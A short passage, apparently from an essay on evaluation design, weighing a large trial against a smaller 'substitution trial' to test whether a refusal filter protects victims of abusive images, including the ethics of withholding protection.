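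This larger trial would probably need dozens of attacks, since one viral picture could outweigh everything else in a small sample. It would also deny some victims protection that might help them. That is defensible only while nobody knows whether the filter works, and any victim who asks for it should get it. The substitution trial needs far fewer attacks and could start with the next one. If most people gave up after a refusal, companies would have a good reason to adopt the filter without waiting for the larger trial. If nearly all of them found a substitute, researchers would still need the larger trial to check whether the substitutes hurt victims less.
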